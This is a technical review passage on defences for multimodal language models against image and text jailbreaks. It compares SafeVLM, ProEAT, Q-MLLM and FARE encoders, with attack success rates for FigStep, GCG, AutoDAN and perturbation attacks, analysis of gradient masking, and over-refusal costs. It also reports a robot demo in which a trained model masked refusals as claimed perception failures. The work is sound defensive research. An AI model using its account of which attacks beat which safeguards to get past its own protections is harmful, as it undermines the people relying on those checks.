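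The head also has a less obvious link to the language model, because the text vectors that steer its attention come from that model's vocabulary. Another model's vectors would make the head weight the picture features wrongly. A developer could avoid this by storing the old model's token vectors with the head. One vector might be enough, because the head classifies only the attention output for the first text token, and LLaVA-1.5 prompts normally start with the same token. If the equations describe the system exactly, the user's words don't affect the classification.

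The added text is the part most likely to survive, since any language model that follows instructions can process it. Whether the new model obeys is a separate matter, and there are measurements of a similar method. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *SHIELD*, used an outside classifier to sort each request into one of 45 categories and add matching safety instructions to the prompt. They tried this on five multimodal models without retraining any of them, using 100 examples from each of five attack sets. They counted harmful answers, refusals and answers that made no sense. The refusal rates below are what remains after subtracting the other two:

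| Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 56% | 15% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 52% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2 | 57% → 60% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% → 61% | 25% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% → 12% | 21% → 52% |

Refusals rose in all five models, but harmful answers clearly fell only in the two LLaVA models. Llama 3.2 had given meaningless answers to 73% of requests, and the instructions turned many of those into refusals and a few into harmful answers. On FigStep's pictures of written requests, Qwen2's rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 86%.

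The best wording also varied between language models. Rules written for each category helped Llama 3.2 more than general rules did. In LLaVA-1.5, general rules cut harmful answers to 54%, while the category rules alone left them at 71%. These results measure how a text cue transfers between language models, although neither the classifier nor the instructions were SafeVLM's. A developer who moved SafeVLM's head to a new language model would need to retest its warning texts and perhaps rewrite them.

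### Later designs

The Visual Guard Module, a later defence from Lee, Kim and colleagues, is tied more closely to the language model. It is also a classifier that identifies the type of harm in a picture, but its input is the average of the image vectors from the language model's last layer, so a change to either the encoder or the language model alters that input. Lee, Kim and colleagues call it a "plug-in component" and also built it into Gemma 3, but for each model they trained it together with the encoder, the connector and LoRA matrices in the language model. That training covers more of the system than SafeVLM's stage I does.

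Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, object to safety parameters that are always active, because these can disturb answers that were already safe. Their system checks for risk while the model generates an answer and switches on a set of LoRA matrices only if it finds any. This addresses the kind of over-caution that SafeVLM showed on harmless pictures. But LoRA matrices modify the weights of a particular language model, so a developer who replaced that model would have to train new ones.

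## ProEAT: training the projector to ignore image perturbations

SafeVLM gives the language model a signal that a picture is dangerous. Lu and colleagues took a different approach in ProEAT, which they described in 2025 and renamed E²AT in a later version. It first trains the connector, which they call the projector, to stop small changes to a picture from affecting what the language model receives. It then trains the connector and the language model together to refuse harmful requests.

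Other groups worked on adversarial training for multimodal models at about the same time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, applied it first to the encoder and then to the whole model. SafeMLLM, the system in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, also alternates between generating adversarial noise and updating the model. Unlike these methods, ProEAT trains the connector in a separate step.

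### The connector step

With E for the encoder and C for the connector, the first step solves

min over C of max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖C(E(x + δ)) − C(E(x))‖²

This is adversarial training with the encoder frozen. The inner part finds the change δ that moves the connector's output furthest, and the outer part reduces that movement. The limit ε is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

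This step needs no labels, harmful pictures or language model, so a developer who changed the encoder could repeat it on ordinary photographs. SafeVLM's first stage, by contrast, needs labelled harmful pictures.

However, the connector can lower this loss without becoming more robust in any useful sense. As Lu and colleagues print the loss, both outputs come from the connector in training, so a connector that gave the same output for every picture would have a loss of zero. Halving all the outputs would cut the loss by three quarters. Measuring the distance from the original connector's clean output would fix this problem. In practice, the second stage includes ordinary tasks, which penalize a connector that discards information, and the trained models can still answer questions about pictures.

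### Joint training with the language model

For the second stage, Lu and colleagues took 520 harmful questions from the AdvBench collection and paired them with perturbed photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. They also added adversarial text to the questions. They mixed in ordinary examples from each model's own training data, such as 80,000 instruction examples for LLaVA. There are two main losses:

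L_adv = −log P(refusal | x + δ, t′)

L_normal = −log P(y | x, t)

Here t′ is the harmful question with its adversarial text, and y is the correct answer to an ordinary question t. The first loss falls as a refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the correct answer becomes more likely.

The balance between them shifts during training. If M_adv and M_normal are moving averages of the two losses, the weight on the first is

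w_adv = M_adv / (M_adv + M_normal)

and the other loss gets the rest. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so training concentrates on whichever task is going worse. Fixed bounds keep either weight from becoming too large or too small.

Lu and colleagues add a third term meant to keep the model's behaviour close to that of a reference model. It subtracts the reference model's losses from the current model's. But if the reference model is frozen, its losses are constants and don't affect the gradient, so the term as printed only rescales the two main losses.

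With joint training, ProEAT does more than teach the connector to ignore image perturbations. L_adv also teaches refusal directly, and it changes the language model's weights as well as the connector's.

### Connector training compared with a robust encoder

Before describing the full method, Lu and colleagues compared connector training with adversarial training of the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used FigStep pictures, which contain a written request, and query-relevant pictures from the MM-SafetyBench test set. The query-relevant pictures show harmful content through generated images or written words and are paired with harmless-looking questions.

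| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | Query-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36% | 32% |
| Robust encoder | 34% | 25% |
| Connector training | 4% | 16% |

These are attack success rates, so the robust encoder barely helped against FigStep and the connector training nearly stopped it. That would be strong support for putting a defence in the connector, but other results for LLaVA make it uncertain. Lu and colleagues give three different pairs of figures for a ProEAT-trained LLaVA with the same accuracy on ordinary questions, 57.7%:

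| Where the figures appear | FigStep | Query-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of defences | 18% | 0% |
| Test of different perturbation limits | 4% | 16% |
| Test of different training attacks | 7% | 27% |

The middle pair is identical to the result for connector training alone, so it is unclear whether the comparison with the robust encoder describes connector training or the full method. All three FigStep figures are well below the robust encoder's 34%, so that advantage holds whichever pair is right. The query-relevant advantage depends on the pair, because the 27% figure is slightly worse than the robust encoder's 25%.

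In mPLUG-Owl2, another multimodal model, however, a robust encoder cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4%, while the full ProEAT method cut it only to 14%. ProEAT did better on query-relevant pictures, where the attack success rate was 3%, compared with 13% for the robust encoder. Lu and colleagues suggest that mPLUG-Owl2 benefits from having had its encoder unfrozen during its original training.

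The type of connector may also matter. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that small perturbations reduced question-answering accuracy far more in models with Q-Former connectors than in models with LLaVA-style connectors. It also found that the number of image vectors did not explain the difference.

### Results on three models

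The main test used JailBreakV-28K, which combines FigStep and query-relevant pictures with three kinds of text attack that researchers first developed against language models. The text column below is the mean of those three, and every cell gives the attack success rate before and after training:

| Model | Language model | Text attacks | FigStep | Query-relevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
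| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 53% → 3% | 36% → 18% | 32% → 0% | 45.2% → 5.4% |
| Bunny-4B | Phi-3-mini | 25% → 0.3% | 42% → 0% | 15% → 0% | 26.6% → 0.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Llama-2-7B | 51% → 6% | 32% → 14% | 31% → 3% | 43.4% → 6.8% |

Lu and colleagues call the overall figure a weighted rate, but it equals the plain average of the rates for the five attack types, three of which are text attacks. Those three account for about 75% of the overall fall in LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2 and 57% in Bunny. Training the projector to ignore image perturbations would not obviously stop a text attack, so most of the overall fall probably comes from the refusal training.

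Ordinary safety training protected against picture attacks at least as well as ProEAT. When LLaVA was fine-tuned on VLGuard, the safety examples mentioned above, the attack success rate was 0% for both FigStep and query-relevant pictures. The overall rate was 11.2%, higher than ProEAT's 5.4%, almost entirely because one kind of text attack, which uses fixed templates, still worked 50% of the time. On the full MM-SafetyBench, the rate was 0% with VLGuard, 1% with ProEAT and 29% with no defence.

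The abstract of E²AT, the later version, describes the same two components, again tested with five attacks on three models, and reports an average margin of 34% over "existing baselines". In the earlier results, 34 percentage points was the average improvement over the same models with no defence. The average lead over the other defences Lu and colleagues tested was about 22 points, and the lead over the best of them ranged from 6 points in LLaVA to 16 in mPLUG-Owl2.

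The paper also reports three attacks on LLaVA that assume the attacker knows about the defence, with 100 attempts each. BAP, which alters both the picture and the text, succeeded 68 times against the original model and twice against the trained one. Two text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, fell from 98 and 100 successes respectively to 8 each. BAP is the most relevant to the connector step because it alters the picture. But the tested model had gone through both training stages, so the result can't separate the connector's contribution from the language model's.

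### The cost to ordinary use

Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, rose from 54.5% to 57.7% in LLaVA and fell from 65.0% to 61.5% in mPLUG-Owl2. For Bunny, Lu and colleagues report a fall from 55.4% to 54.7%, but this seems to come from a different version of the model than the one with the 0.2% attack rate. In their results for each epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy was 54.7% after the first, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. Attack rates were as low as the published ones only after the second and third epochs, when accuracy was 52.7% and 51.3%.

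The wording of the refusals also affected the balance. When LLaVA learned a single stock refusal, both picture attacks fell to 0%, but it turned away legitimate questions too, and its accuracy was 50.5%. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, accuracy was 57.7% and FigStep's success rate was 18%. (The accompanying text attributes the 18% to the stock refusal, contradicting the table.)

In a demonstration with a robot arm, the trained model declined three hazardous commands, including one to put a knife on a teddy bear. Each time it answered that it couldn't determine where the objects were. Such an answer is hard to distinguish from a real failure to see the objects, and Lu and colleagues describe no matching trials with harmless commands.

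### Where the protection sits

Lu and colleagues trained several versions of Bunny for one epoch each, leaving out different parts of the method:

| Version of Bunny | Text attacks | FigStep | Query-relevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 42% | 15% | 27% |
| Without the connector step | 3% | 32% | 5% | 9% |
| With the connector step | 3% | 23% | 2% | 7% |
| Without image perturbations | 36% | 14% | 14% | 27% |
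| Without adversarial text | 7% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

Nearly nine tenths of the overall improvement appeared without the connector step. The rates for all three text attacks were identical with and without the step. It helped only with images, where it accounted for about three eighths of the improvement. That would be a worthwhile contribution for a defence meant to protect the image path.

The difference may also amount to only a few test items. Every FigStep rate for the trained versions in this experiment matches a count of successes out of 22 pictures, and every rate for one of the text attacks matches a count out of 13. If FigStep had only 22 pictures here, the connector step reduced the successes from seven to five. Lu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so chance could account for a difference that small. In a separate table, Bunny has the same 54.7% accuracy after one epoch,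 but its FigStep rate is 17% instead of 23%.

The version without image perturbations is the most surprising. With no perturbation, the connector's clean and perturbed outputs are identical, so the connector step has nothing to correct. This version therefore lacks effective invariance training, as does the one without the connector step, yet its overall rate is 27% and the other's is 9%. The perturbed images seem to matter mainly in joint training, where the model learns to refuse when given them. It is unclear why removing them leaves the model so open to text attacks, since this version was still trained on adversarial text.

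Adaptive weighting seems to help accuracy more than safety. When Bunny was trained with adaptive rather than fixed weights, its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.7%, but its overall attack rate also rose, from 6% to 7%.

None of these versions shows how much protection is in the language model alone, because joint training changes the connector too. Lu and colleagues could settle this without new training by testing the trained connector with the original language model and the original connector with the trained language model.

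### Small perturbations and images of written text

Neither FigStep nor the query-relevant set relies on tiny changes to pixels. A FigStep image contains large, legible text, while connector training only compares an image with slightly altered copies of itself. A connector could do this perfectly and still pass every word to the language model, so the drop in FigStep's success rate from 36% to 4% needs another explanation.

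One possible explanation is that the connector loses fine detail, including the strokes of letters. When Lu and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in LLaVA from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255, FigStep's success rate fell from 23% to 4% and then 0%. They compare the effect of the largest limit to removing noise from a picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. If this explanation is right, the trained model should also be worse at reading harmless signs and documents. Lu and colleagues didn't report a reading test, and LLaVA-Bench is too broad to reveal such a loss.

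Studies of CLIP make it plausible that a connector could suppress written words specifically. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces much of the encoder's response to written words to specific components. Intervening on those components without further training made several multimodal models more accurate on pictures containing misleading words. *Dyslexify* (2025) also locates information about written words in particular attention heads. So written words already have a partly separate representation before they reach the connector. But the invariance loss would suppress that representation only if small perturbations also disturbed it, and nobody has checked whether they do.

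Other evidence suggests that robust training leaves a model responsive to words. When Wang and colleagues searched for harmful pixel perturbations against their robustly trained version of LLaVA, writing began to appear in the images, because words were an effective way to influence the model. Their training covered both the encoder and the language model, so it was more extensive than ProEAT's connector step. They also report that adversarially training a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder "crashed" the model. Lu and colleagues used a similar encoder and don't mention this problem.

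An encoder's resistance to misleading words in images can also fail to carry over to the complete model. *SCAM* (2025) describes a LLaVA trained with an encoder that was harder to mislead this way on its own, but the complete model was no more resistant than the original LLaVA.

A simpler explanation is that the language model learned to refuse. According to *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024), safety fine-tuning and protective system prompts can reduce attack success rates on such test sets to about zero, and the VLGuard result above fits that. A low FigStep rate is therefore weak evidence that the connector is robust. The duplicated figures matter because refusal training can't explain the 4% if it came from connector training alone. Refusal training also doesn't fully explain the Bunny result, where FigStep still succeeded 32% of the time after an epoch of joint training without the connector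 step.

### Repeating the recipe and moving the weights

LLaVA, Bunny and mPLUG-Owl2 use different language models, and their encoders and connectors also vary. ProEAT lowered the attack rate in all three, which is good evidence that a developer could get a similar result by applying the method to another model. But ProEAT retrained each model from its own weights, so these results don't show that a connector trained in one system would protect another.

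The invariance loss depends only on the encoder and the connector, so if a developer replaced the language model and kept both unchanged, a perturbation would move the connector's output exactly as much as before. The new model might still react more strongly to that movement than the old one did. The swap would also remove the refusals that joint training put into the old language model, which could be most of the protection, judging by the Bunny experiment.

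Changing the encoder would keep the trained language model but could undo the invariance, as in the worked example. Repeating the connector step would be the natural remedy, but the encoder change would then be a refitted swap.

LLaVA's language model, Vicuna-7B v1.5, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, and the two use vectors of the same width. Attaching LLaVA's ProEAT-trained connector, unchanged, to Llama-2-chat would therefore be a practical first test of whether the safety training survives a change of language model. The same swap with an ordinary LLaVA connector would serve as the control, since Llama-2-chat might refuse many of the requests on its own.

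## Q-MLLM: a connector that replaces image features with entries from a codebook

ProEAT trains a connector to reduce the effect of small perturbations. Q-MLLM, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to remove such perturbations. Its connector replaces each image vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook, so slightly different pictures can reach the language model as identical input. A second codebook is used in a defence based on detection.

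### Rounding with a three-entry codebook

This kind of rounding is called vector quantization. For example, suppose a codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the image vector is (0.8, 0.1). Its squared distances to the three entries are 0.65, 0.05 and 1.45, so the output is the nearest entry, (1, 0). If an attacker shifts the vector to (0.6, 0.1), the output is still (1, 0).

Near a border, however, rounding enlarges small changes. The vector (0.52, 0.1) rounds to (1, 0), but (0.48, 0.1) rounds to (0, 0). A change of 0.04 in the input becomes a change of 1 in the output, 25 times as large.

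The output is constant within each region, so its gradient there is zero, and it jumps at the borders, where it has no gradient. Training needs gradients, so *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) approximates them by copying the gradient from the lookup's output straight to its input, as if the lookup weren't there. It also adds two losses, one that moves entries towards the vectors that select them and one that keeps vectors close to their entries. Q-MLLM uses both losses and also approximates the gradient.

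### Patches and whole images

Q-MLLM uses LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder but keeps the whole-image vector that LLaVA discards. A linear projection widens it and the 576 patch vectors to the language model's width, and each vector then goes to one of two codebooks:

- The patch codebook has 16,000 entries. The language model receives the nearest entry to each patch vector instead of the vector itself. Choosing among 16,000 entries takes about 14 bits, so the patches convey at most about 1,000 bytes about any picture.
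- The semantic codebook has 128 entries, some of which carry a harmful label. The system rejects a picture if its whole-image vector is closest to one of these.

In symbols, with E₀(x) for the whole-image vector, P for the projection, eⱼ for the semantic entries and M for the table of labels:

k = argmin over j of ‖P E₀(x) − eⱼ‖²

reject if M(k) ≠ neutral

### Labelling the entries

Zhao and colleagues labelled the codebook entries in a calibration step after training. They used 50 pictures from each of seven harmful categories (pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives) and 500 neutral pictures, and recorded which entry each picture mapped to. An entry received a harmful category's label if more than 60% of the pictures mapped to it came from that category. Otherwise it counted as neutral.

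For example, an entry selected by 30 gun pictures and 10 neutral ones is 75% guns, so it becomes a gun entry. But an entry selected by 25 gun pictures and 20 knife pictures is 56% guns, so it counts as neutral even though all the pictures that selected it are harmful. Adding the harmful categories together before applying the threshold would fix this. The problem may seldom matter in practice, because most categories were concentrated on one or two entries.

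The labels were stable. Across five random calibration sets, raising the threshold from 40% to 80% lowered average detection only from 76.7% to 75.7%, and false positives from 3.8% to 3.0%.

### Two stages of training

Q-MLLM is trained in the same two stages as LLaVA-1.5, on the same data. The first stage trains only the projection and both codebooks. It uses the quantization losses, a loss on the language model's caption, and a loss that pulls the selected semantic entry towards the caption's vector in the language model's last layer. The original language model therefore shapes the semantic codebook, although it has no part in rejecting pictures later.

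In the second stage, the projection and codebooks stay frozen and only the language model is trained. Neither stage uses harmful pictures for safety training. The two stages took 15.5 and 14.6 GPU-hours, compared with 14.8 and 14.5 for an ordinary LLaVA-1.5.

### Safety scores

Zhao and colleagues tested two attacks that perturb pictures. ImgJP seeks a perturbation that makes the model agree to harmful requests, and VAA seeks one that makes toxic text more likely. They also used FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The table gives defence success rates, where higher is safer, except in the last column:

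| System | ImgJP, no limit | VAA | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Jailbreak average | Harmful pictures | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.2% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| MLLM-Protector | 93.3% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 83.4% | 91.7% | 53.3% | 2.3% |
| ETA | 94.6% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 54.7% | 4.6% |
| SafeCLIP | – | – | – | – | – | 66.8% | 3.2% |
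| Q-MLLM | 100% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 98.4% | 75.9% | 3.6% |

MLLM-Protector and ETA check the model's answers. SafeCLIP, an earlier method by the same group, filters images. The jailbreak average includes two more ImgJP tests with limited perturbations, so ImgJP makes up half of it.

The two averages measure different parts of the system. In the jailbreak tests with perturbed pictures, the harmful request arrives as text, and the language model has to refuse it. Q-MLLM's language model refused 97.5% to 100% of harmful requests when no picture was attached, so the connector has to keep the picture from undoing that refusal. With harmful pictures, the defence depends almost entirely on the detector. It classified 92.3% of pornographic pictures correctly, which equals the defence success rate for that category.

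For harmful pictures, GPT-4o had instructions to count any reference to the listed categories as a failure, so a model could fail by accurately describing a glass of wine. This strict standard helps explain LLaVA's 1.0%. Detection ranged from 62.9% for insulting gestures to 92.3% for pornography. With a false positive rate of 3.6%, about four in five rejected pictures would be harmless if only 1% of uploads were harmful.

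The jailbreak comparison between Q-MLLM and LLaVA may not be fair, because the two may use different language models. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna-7B. Zhao and colleagues say Q-MLLM uses Llama-2-7B, but they cite the Vicuna announcement for it. They also don't report results for a version without the codebooks, which would have isolated the effect of quantization.

### The cost to ordinary use

Q-MLLM averaged 78.9 on POPE, the test of which objects a picture contains, compared with 83.3 for LLaVA. It was more accurate than LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures (66.2% vs. 61.2%). On MM-Vet, a broader test, its total score was slightly lower than LLaVA's (27.9 vs. 29.2), but the gap in recognition scores was larger (27.2 vs. 33.1).

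The score for reading text in pictures fell only from 21.2 to 19.4, so the model probably still receives most of FigStep's words. This counts against Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the FigStep result, which is that quantization degrades the harmful content. Further training on a richer dataset brought Q-MLLM's general scores up to or above LLaVA's, but Zhao and colleagues report no safety scores for that version.

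### The "arguable" exception

The abstract describes a perfect defence against jailbreaks except in one "arguable" case. That case, the only failure among VAA's 40 requests, was a request for a tweet defending a racist claim about crime. The model also complied without a picture, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the language model's safety training rather than the connector. After they edited the model to refuse that request, the VAA score rose to 100%.

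Their explanation is reasonable for VAA, but the abstract omits the failures on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, about 3.5% of attempts on each. The model refused all of those requests when they came as text alone. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these failures show a limit of quantization.

### Real robustness or hidden gradients

The perturbation attacks had full access to Q-MLLM's weights and gradients. The attack's loss fell steadily against LLaVA, but against Q-MLLM it stopped falling after about 250 steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lookup blocks the gradient an attacker needs, and that small steps can't move a vector out of its region.

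Gradient masking could also produce this pattern. It occurs when a defence deprives an attack of useful gradients but harmful perturbations still exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack can fail for this reason, and they see very limited use in tests with attacks that aren't adapted to the defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set a discouraging precedent in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly by approximating the gradients and adapting their attacks in other ways. One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced continuous pixel values with discrete ones. Its accuracy on perturbed images was 50% in the original test and 0% in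 theirs.

Codebooks have failed in a similar way. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked UniTok-MLLM, which also passes pictures through codebooks to a language model. Using the copied gradient that makes codebooks trainable, and a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the limit in ProEAT's training, they reduced accuracy on questions about pictures from 66.9% to 10.0%. Rounding did not cancel out the changes in FuseLIP, which also has a codebook. Even unsuccessful attacks changed about 125 of the 128 entries that represented a picture. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) also found jailbreak images for a model with a codebook, though fewer worked when the real quantization step was in place.

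An attack on Q-MLLM fails even with no limit on distortion, which is one of the warning signs of gradient obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues list. The sign means less here than it would for an image classifier, where an attacker with no limit can substitute a different picture. There may be no picture that would make Q-MLLM's language model comply with a harmful request. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list doesn't cover every case, so the absence of warning signs wouldn't rule out gradient obfuscation either.

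Zhao and colleagues reply that quantization is a structural barrier and doesn't depend on recognizing particular attacks. They offer no guarantee against random search, which needs no gradients, but they expect it to be difficult because the language model is large and the attacker can use only 16,000 patch entries. That is weak reassurance, since 16,000 entries in 576 positions allow about 10^2,421 combinations. GCG searches over text tokens, which are also discrete, and it nearly always succeeded against LLaVA in Lu and colleagues' tests.

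They also don't explain how their attacks computed gradients through the lookup. The early fall in the loss suggests that the lookup didn't completely block useful gradients. An attack that used the copied gradient throughout would be a much better test.

Quantization may still provide some real protection. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) found that game-playing and control agents were more robust when quantization left less difference between clean and perturbed inputs. But its Atari tests used attacks of ten steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies the same idea to radio signals, training the codebook to keep only the features that matter.

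The detector has had less testing than the patch codebook. Zhao and colleagues showed it only unaltered harmful pictures, so they didn't test whether a perturbation could make a picture of a gun match a neutral entry. Blocking gradients at the lookup wouldn't prevent this, because the distances to the entries change smoothly with the pixels and only the final choice of entry is discrete.

### Changing the language model

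Zhao and colleagues trained three versions of Q-MLLM:

| Version | Jailbreak average | Harmful pictures | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| CLIP with Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| InstructBLIP, with a different encoder and a Q-Former | 95.9% | 62.8% | 6.6% |

After retraining, detection of harmful pictures barely changed with a new language model but fell by 13 points with a new encoder and connector. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the new encoder's features matching text less closely than CLIP's do.

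The design suggests the detector could survive a drop-in swap of the language model. The rejection rule uses E₀, P, the semantic entries and M, but not L. If a developer keeps those four unchanged, the detector will accept and reject the same pictures with any language model. Unlike a signal defence, this rule guarantees that the new model can't undo a rejection, because the model never receives the rejected picture.

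The projection is the likely point of failure. Q-MLLM uses the same projection for patches and whole images, so refitting it to a new language model would also move the whole-image vectors away from their labelled entries. To avoid this, the developer could keep a frozen copy of the old projection just for the detector. If the projection is a single matrix, as the equations indicate, the copy and the semantic codebook would together contain about 4.7 million numbers.

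The protection against jailbreaks is less portable, because it depends on how readily the new language model refuses and the patch entries were fitted to the old one. After a swap, the old projection and codebook could still choose the entries, while 16,000 replacement vectors are trained for the new language model. The boundaries between entries would not move, but the new model might react differently to the same changes of entry.

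Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both use vectors of width 4,096, so a developer could attach the first version's connector to Llama-3-8B without retraining. The detector's decisions should stay the same, and the developer could then measure how much of the jailbreak defence remained.

### Changing the encoder

A new encoder would be more disruptive, because both codebooks are fitted to the old encoder's features. If the new features are rotated, as in the two-number model, pictures will map to different entries and the old labels will no longer apply.

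Relabelling needs no gradient training. The developer would run the 850 calibration pictures through the new encoder and count again. This would take about 17 minutes even at 1.18 seconds per picture, the time Q-MLLM takes for a full answer. SafeVLM's safety head, by contrast, would need retraining on thousands of labelled pictures. Relabelling could be enough for the detector if each kind of harmful picture still mapped to entries that few neutral pictures shared.

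The detector can't separate pictures that select the same entry. Suppose 300 of the 350 harmful pictures and 400 of the 500 neutral ones select one entry. No harmful category can supply more than 50 of those 700 pictures, or about 7%, so the entry counts as neutral and the detector misses all 300 harmful pictures. Lowering the threshold below 7% would make it reject most neutral pictures. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes a related problem, codebook collapse, in which a few entries are used most of the time, and notes that it is common with high-dimensional vectors. The remedy is to retrain the projection and codebook.

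Relabelling also doesn't fix the patch codebook. The language model would receive entries that no longer match what the patches show, so ordinary descriptions would get worse even if the detector recovered.

A codebook can survive a change of encoder if the new encoder reproduces the old features. Bhagwatkar and colleagues adversarially trained UniTok's encoder so that its output for a perturbed picture matched the original encoder's output for the clean one. Using the original output as a fixed target avoids the flaw in ProEAT's printed loss. They then put the new encoder into UniTok-MLLM without changing the codebook or language model. When the encoder was trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 66.9% to 59.1%, but accuracy under attacks of up to 2/255 rose from 10.0% to 47.1%. The test measured transfer to a new encoder directly, but that encoder was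 a fine-tuned copy of the old one, and the test didn't involve harmful-picture labels.

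## Changing the encoder: experiments with robust image encoders in LLaVA

Bhagwatkar and colleagues could replace UniTok's encoder and keep the rest of the model because they had trained the new encoder to imitate the old one. Other researchers have used the same approach to make LLaVA's encoder more robust, and some have tried encoders that don't imitate the original. None of these experiments involves a connector with safety training, but they measure how much an ordinary connector depends on its encoder. One of them also tests adversarial training of the connector and language model, with a much worse result than ProEAT's.

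### Hardening CLIP while keeping the old connector

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, a way of adversarially training CLIP so that existing models can use the new version as a direct replacement. With E for the original encoder and E′ for the new one, training solves

min over E′ of max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

This loss has the same form as the one in ProEAT's connector step, but it trains the encoder, using the frozen original encoder to provide a fixed target.

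This loss makes the encoder both compatible with the old connector and robust. Because δ can be zero, a small loss means E′(x) is close to E(x), so the connector receives vectors much like those it was trained on. If the distance is at most d for every allowed perturbation, the new encoder's outputs for the clean and perturbed pictures are within 2d of each other.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why this can disrupt a connector. TeCoA uses only ImageNet's class names, so the features of other things can drift. It also depends on the angle between image and text vectors but not on their lengths. A connector receives vectors without their lengths normalized, so a change in length that doesn't affect classification can still alter the language model's input.

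Training FARE took two passes through ImageNet, without labels, and about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo 9B without changing either model's connector or language model. OpenFlamingo has a different language model, MPT-7B, and uses cross-attention instead of LLaVA's two-layer connector. Each score below is an average over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, for encoders trained with a limit of 4/255. The attacker had access to the whole model's gradients.

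| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

In these tests, the old connectors kept working after a drop-in encoder swap, and the same encoder made two quite different systems somewhat more robust. However, LLaVA's average score on clean inputs fell by about 15%, and its F1 score on POPE fell from 84.5 to 76.3. A milder version of FARE, trained with a limit of 2/255, kept more of LLaVA's ability, with a clean average of 71.1 and a POPE F1 score of 80.8. It scored 20.1 under the same attack.

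The loss is applied to E(x), which Schlarmann and colleagues define as the whole-image vector that CLIP compares with text. LLaVA instead uses the patch vectors, which the loss affects only indirectly. This mismatch may explain part of the drop in performance.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on 40 harmful requests, pairing each with either an unaltered or an adversarially perturbed picture. With unaltered pictures, LLaVA complied with 12 requests when it used CLIP and 13 when it used FARE. Perturbations of up to 32/255 raised the count to 28 with CLIP but only 16 with FARE. At 64/255, the counts were 36 and 23. FARE therefore prevented much of the extra compliance that the perturbations caused, but it did not reduce compliance with requests the language model would have answered anyway. They call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

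*Sim-CLIP* (2024) describes another plug-and-play encoder, made by adversarial training without labels. In its tests, attacks meant to make the model produce a chosen sentence succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary CLIP and never with Sim-CLIP when changes to the image were limited to 4/255. FARE also stopped all 150 such attacks in Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments.

An encoder of this kind would be the easiest to try with a defended connector. Judging from the two designs, Q-MLLM's detector looks like a good candidate, because it classifies the whole-image vector, which is close to what FARE's loss preserves. But FARE was trained on ImageNet pictures, so its features for guns or pornography could have drifted more than the ordinary scores suggest.

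### Encoders that don't imitate CLIP

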